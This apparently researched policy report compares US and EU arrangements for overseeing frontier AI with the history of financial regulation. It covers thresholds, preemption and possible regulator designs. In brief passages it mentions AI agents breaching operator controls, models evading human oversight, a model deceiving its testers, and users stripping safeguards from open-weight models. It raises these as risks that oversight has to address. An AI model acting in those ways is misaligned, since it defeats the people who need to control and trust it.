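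Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and benefits and on what the federal government should do. Its charter includes finding ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Force's role is to coordinate and advise. Representative Lori Trahan has criticized it for lacking a basis in legislation.

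### Whether federal law overrides the states

No federal statute overrides the state frontier laws as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

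In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement saying that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act when they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling by late November.

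Pressure from the administration has had more effect in state legislatures. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah Republican's frontier AI bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The administration's opposition may not have been the only reason for either outcome.

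The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

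In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need consistent rules across all fifty states. Trahan's version would not guarantee that, because stricter state rules would survive. Congress also has to settle which of its committees oversee AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

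### One model in four uses

SB 53 applies in full to a company that has $2 billion in annual revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Who else has authority depends on how people use the model.

| Use | Who has authority | What lies outside that authority |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer builds it into a device that reads scans | FDA, over the device and its manufacturer | The FDA's quality rules generally exempt suppliers of components, so it would not normally inspect how the developer trained the model |
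| A large national bank uses it to decide on loans | OCC, which can also examine the supplier's service; CFPB, for consumer law | The developer's work for other customers |
| The developer offers it as a public chatbot | FTC and state attorneys general, for deception and unfair practices | No federal agency has general power to approve a chatbot before release |
| The developer uses it internally for AI research | California's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries and incident reports; the attorney general enforces those duties | No federal agency appears to have general power to inspect this use or require notice of it |

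The law also requires the bank to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, even if the bank does not understand its supplier's model.

AI models receive the least outside supervision when their developers use them internally. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction and breach their operator's controls. They advise developers to limit agents' network access, test shutdown procedures and preserve evidence. But The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that following the guidance and sharing AI-specific details with the government are both voluntary. Existing duties to report cyber incidents still apply, and prosecutors can act if someone uses an agent to break into a computer illegally. California's law goes further by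 requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers must normally send the state a summary every three months, but the Office of Emergency Services cannot order them to stop the research.

### How the European Union divides the work

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and national authorities oversee most uses of AI models.

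The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California. The 6 × 10²⁵ model described earlier would exceed the threshold in Europe but not in California. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation that does. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

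National authorities oversee the organizations that assess the medical device before sale. The national financial supervisor would normally oversee the bank's use of AI in loan decisions, though most of the act's duties for such high-risk uses do not yet apply. The AI Office oversees the chatbot if the same company developed both the chatbot and its underlying model. Otherwise, a national authority does.

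The act also deals with part of the supplier problem. A developer must give technical information to companies that build on its general-purpose model. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The NCUA has no comparable way to get information from a credit union's supplier.

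Oversight of developers' internal research is weak in Europe too. The act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. A company may therefore have no obligations to the AI Office for a model that it never releases and uses only for internal work that does not affect outsiders' rights.

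## What the financial record suggests for AI oversight

Some writers on AI look to the history of financial regulation for guidance. Paech (2026), in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, describes the current arguments over AI rules as a repeat of what financial regulators went through before 2008. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, is warier of borrowing from finance. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's supervision.

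The financial record suggests five lessons for AI, but each rests on a comparison that may fail.

### How AI differs from finance

The United States has several thousand banks, while *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms developing frontier AI at five to ten. A regulator could know each of these AI firms well, but it would also depend on them for information and trained staff, which increases the risk of capture.

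AI developers do not face a creditor run, because a chatbot's users gain nothing by leaving first. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that, as a result, AI lacks the early warning that finance gets when lenders continually reprice risk, and no authority can contain the spread of a harmful system the way a central bank can lend to stop a panic. Trouble could still spread quickly, because many firms depend on the same few models and cloud providers.

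AI also changes faster than finance. Mehta estimates that AI capability doubles in anywhere from weeks to a few quarters, whereas credit cycles last years, so an AI law could be out of date before the agency responsible for it is fully staffed. Regulators can also take decades to settle who oversees what. The SEC and the CFTC have disputed the border between securities and futures since 1975.

Paech also argues that financial supervisors after 2008 could at least agree that they wanted stability, while governments regulating digital technology disagree about privacy, competition and free expression. Better coordination cannot settle those political disputes.

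### Legal definitions age

Congress defined "security" in 1934 and widened "commodity" in 1974. Regulators later had to apply both definitions to products nobody had in mind at the time, such as crypto tokens. Thresholds for training computation in AI law may likewise fit later systems poorly.

These thresholds once made sense because governments could track the resources used in large training runs and roughly predict from them how capable a model would be (Caputo, 2025). The link between training resources and capability has since weakened. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more time to work on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models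 in mathematics and coding.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The developer has raised the success rate from 5 to 92 percent without further training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation during use. None of the threshold rules Ansari surveys counts that computation. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), however, many current techniques plateau, so an old model given 100,000 times as much computation might be unable to use most of it.

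A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations and 165 would exceed Europe's threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator might then spend most of its time on models well behind the frontier.

The parallel with "security" and "commodity" is an inference from the financial record that none of these writers makes. Its weakness is that courts can interpret a word like "security" broadly but can't do the same with a numerical threshold. Lawyers argued for years over whether a token was a security, whereas everyone may agree that a model is below the threshold and still think it is dangerous.

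A numerical threshold is at least easy to amend. Rules could instead define the frontier relative to the best systems, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does by covering general-purpose systems no more than a year behind them. This definition keeps up with the technology, but a developer starting to train a model may not know whether the rules will apply.

### Activity moves to the lightest legal form

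Banks that guaranteed conduits held a tenth of the capital that the same loans would have required on their own books. An AI developer could similarly face lighter requirements if it kept a model for internal use, built a system from many small models, or released open weights, which means publishing a model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it.

Suppose a developer trains eight specialized models with 2 × 10²⁵ operations each and connects them. Training them takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but no single model crosses California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that dozens or hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could also hide much of their work if they did not have to count discarded training runs.

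Open-weight models are harder to supervise because their developers no longer control them. Ansari notes that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and that compressed models can run on consumer hardware, outside any cloud provider's control.

Paech proposes applying the same rules to activities that carry the same risks, whatever their legal form. But the comparison with conduits may exaggerate how much AI developers respond to the law. They have good technical reasons to test models internally and to build small ones, which cost less to run. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez found evidence that capital rules influenced banks, but there appears to be no evidence that AI developers choose a form of release to avoid regulation. California's law mostly requires disclosure, so developers would save much less by avoiding it than banks saved on capital. Stricter duties would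 give developers more reason to avoid regulation.

### A council that can only recommend moves slowly

FSOC's recommendations are not binding, as Dinwoodie (2024) noted in congressional testimony, and the SEC took years to reform money market funds despite FSOC's pressure. The nearest AI counterpart is the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Judging from FSOC's history, the force could suffer the same delays.

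The Force may get faster results than FSOC did. In 2012 the SEC's commissioners could resist the Treasury Secretary. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Agencies therefore have more reason to follow advice from a body close to him. The next president could reverse that advice just as quickly, and White House support cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld.

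FSOC's binding powers have a mixed record. None of its four designations of nonbank companies lasted, but the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* notes that eight payment, clearing and settlement systems have remained designated since 2012. Those systems already had regulators, which only had to apply stricter standards. Designating a frontier AI developer would be more like designating MetLife, one of the four companies, because the government would first have to set up a supervisor for it.

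### Regulators need shared data before a crisis

In 2008, no agency could say who was exposed to Lehman Brothers. Paech concludes from the crisis that regulators must use reporting duties to gather information in advance. For AI, this would mean collecting reports of incidents and of the computation that developers use.

Mehta proposes that developers send such reports to a government clearing house. Suppose the same trick for bypassing safeguards works on models at three companies. Each company would see only one incident, but the clearing house would see a weakness across the industry. Archegos's banks were in a similar position to the companies, since each saw only the position Archegos held with it.

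The Treasury is setting up a narrower clearing house for software vulnerabilities under the June 2026 executive order, but companies don't have to take part. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that a purely voluntary arrangement would put the banking system and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well.

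AI data are harder to combine than financial data. A regulator can add three loans to the same fund, but it has no common unit for capability. Mehta suggests estimating a model's potential for harm as

C × A × R,

where C is its effective training computation, A its autonomy and R its reach, the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and an autonomy of 0.8. If its reach is 0.5, it scores 8 × 10²⁵. If the developer uses it only internally and its reach is 0.01, the score falls to 1.6 × 10²⁴, a fiftieth as much. Mehta would set a minimum for R so that a powerful internal model does not look harmless. Even so, the formula relies on training computation and on two judgments that a developer would want to keep low, as banks wanted low risk weights.

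Collecting the data also creates new risks. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. Mehta worries that a government could use safety reports to coerce companies, and wants legal limits on how it can use them. Officials could start more modestly with incident reports and total computing use, which they can compare without first agreeing on how to measure capability.

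### First mandates persist

The House and Senate agriculture committees still oversee the CFTC, although most of its work now has little to do with farming. Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that the way Congress organizes itself makes it pass too few laws against future harms, and that existing laws tend to become less effective over time.

Lawmakers are already disputing who in Congress should handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that in October Hakeem Jeffries, expected to become House speaker in January, declined to rule out a special AI panel, which some incoming committee leaders oppose. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over him as leader on 1 December.

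Companies can also come to depend on a mandate. Steele (2026) warns in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents. Thomas notes that in a FINRA-style body, the definition of a frontier developer would determine who bears the costs and who votes on the rules.

AI institutions such as the federal testing centre have changed quickly so far, but the centre has no statute of its own. The CFTC's history suggests that an agency with a founding law, its own committees and a regulated industry would be much harder to change.

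Delaying AI oversight also has drawbacks. Paech points out that the European Union will exempt some AI systems in use before its new deadlines, and that business practices become harder to undo each year.

### Five designs and an unforeseen capability

Members of both parties support mandatory rules for frontier developers, but divided government makes it uncertain what will pass, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

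Suppose Congress passes a law covering only single models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A year later, a developer discovers that a thousand copies of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can together run a hacking campaign that one copy cannot. What happened next would depend on who enforces the law and what other powers they have.

| Design | Who could act | Likely obstacle | Most useful addition |
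|---|---|---|---|
| Single frontier agency | The agency, if it also has power over groups of models | A founding law limited to single large models | Residual authority over new risks |
| Sectoral agencies with a technical centre | The agency responsible for cybersecurity | A capability that belongs to no agency's field | Residual authority for the centre |
| Council with designation power | The council, by placing the developer under supervision | The need to prove the danger first | A deadline for deciding |
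| Entity-based regulation | The developer's supervisor, whatever the model's size | A small company with the same capability | Regular review of which companies the law covers |
| Licensed private auditors | Auditors, by adding a test | No power to stop the developer | A public agency that can issue orders |

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so it would apply to the model in this example. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, which would help if the number became outdated, but less if training computation stopped being a good measure of danger. Thomas considers a new independent agency the cleanest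 option but the hardest to get through Congress, and thinks it could take years to set up.

Frazier prefers to build on the existing agencies. Private bodies would test models for particular risks, each supervised by an agency that knows the field, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking. The federal testing centre would set common thresholds and minimum tests. This plan fits the hacking campaign well but not a model that deceives its testers, because no existing agency specializes in that problem. Frazier also concedes that developers might shop for the easiest evaluator, as thrifts and banks did for regulators.

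Mehta would let officials designate "systemically important" AI institutions and apply stricter safeguards to everything they do. Congress would not have to predict a capability, but the MetLife case shows how hard it can be to prove a danger before it causes harm. One alternative, inferred from FSOC's record, would be to cover every developer above a certain size automatically and let the council release those that pose little risk.

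Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for entity-based regulation comes close to that. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research to develop broadly capable AI. Such a company might have to regularly disclose any major new capability in the models it is training, storing or using. The law would not need to define when a changed model counts as a new one. It could also cover risks outside the models, such as an employee sabotaging security systems.

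Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They contrast both with medicines, which rarely become riskier after they leave the factory. But banking also shows the weakness of rules that apply only to certain firms, because conduits did bank-like business without being banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger for regulation is harder to avoid than a bank charter because it depends on spending. If a developer split $1.2 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries, each would spend only $400 million, but regulators could add the amounts together using common-control tests like those in banking law.

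Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to another objection, that dangerous capabilities might spread to many small developers, and admit that they have no very good answer to it. In *Regulating Entities and Activities*, Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz treat rules for large nonbanks and rules for risky financial activities as complementary. AI may likewise need rules for both large developers and risky activities.

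Private auditors could update their tests faster than a government agency, but if developers pay them, they face the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, when issuers paid for their own ratings. An alternative to competing auditors is a single supervised industry body. In July 2026, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board of such a body. The supervising agency could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

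Frazier doubts that such a body would stay fast. In the 1930s the SEC let stock exchanges largely govern themselves and planned to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Gaps in the exchanges' performance led Congress to expand the SEC's control in 1975, which brought more approvals and reviews. Frazier thinks some of that control was justified, but it reduced the speed and flexibility that self-regulation had promised.

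### Review clauses, sunset dates and residual authority

A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule on a fixed schedule. Mehta suggests reviewing reporting requirements at least once a year, with a faster route for emergencies. But a review can fail to happen, like the study that was supposed to end the temporary ban on single-stock futures. A review clause would be stronger if it specified what happens when officials miss the deadline.

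A sunset date ends a law or power unless Congress renews it. Mehta favours sunset clauses partly to prevent a government from continuing to use a reporting system for purposes Congress did not intend. A June 2026 bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for only three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A sunset date forces Congress to debate a law again, but does not guarantee that Congress will redesign it. Since 1974, Congress has authorized the CFTC only for limited periods, yet it kept funding the agency after the authorization lapsed in 2013. If Congress is deadlocked, a sunset date could also end protection while the danger remains.

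Residual authority lets an agency deal with risks that its founding law does not name. The phrase "investment contract" gave the SEC similar authority, but it also left companies uncertain for years. Courts might also read such a power narrowly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great importance.

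One compromise, which none of these proposals contains, would be to let the agency temporarily restrict a newly discovered capability. The agency would first have to give reasons that a court could review, and the restriction would end after, say, 180 days unless the agency had adopted a formal rule within the powers Congress gave it.

### The case against a single AI regulator

Britain's integrated regulator did not prevent the failure of Northern Rock. In the United States, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Federal Reserve had powers over risky lending but used them late or not at all. Opponents of a new AI agency can reasonably ask that existing agencies use their powers first.

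Early consolidation could also make a mistake permanent. If Congress had created a single AI agency in 2023 and organized its staff and rules around training computation, the agency would have relied on a measure that o1 made less useful a year later. When there are several regulators, one can notice what another misses, as the FDIC did at Washington Mutual. Frazier wants AI evaluators to audit one another for the same reason.

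These arguments are strong against giving one new agency all authority over AI, but weaker against granting specific powers that no agency has. Several regulators can correct one another only if at least one of them has the authority to inspect, and no federal agency seems to have that authority over developers' internal use of their models.
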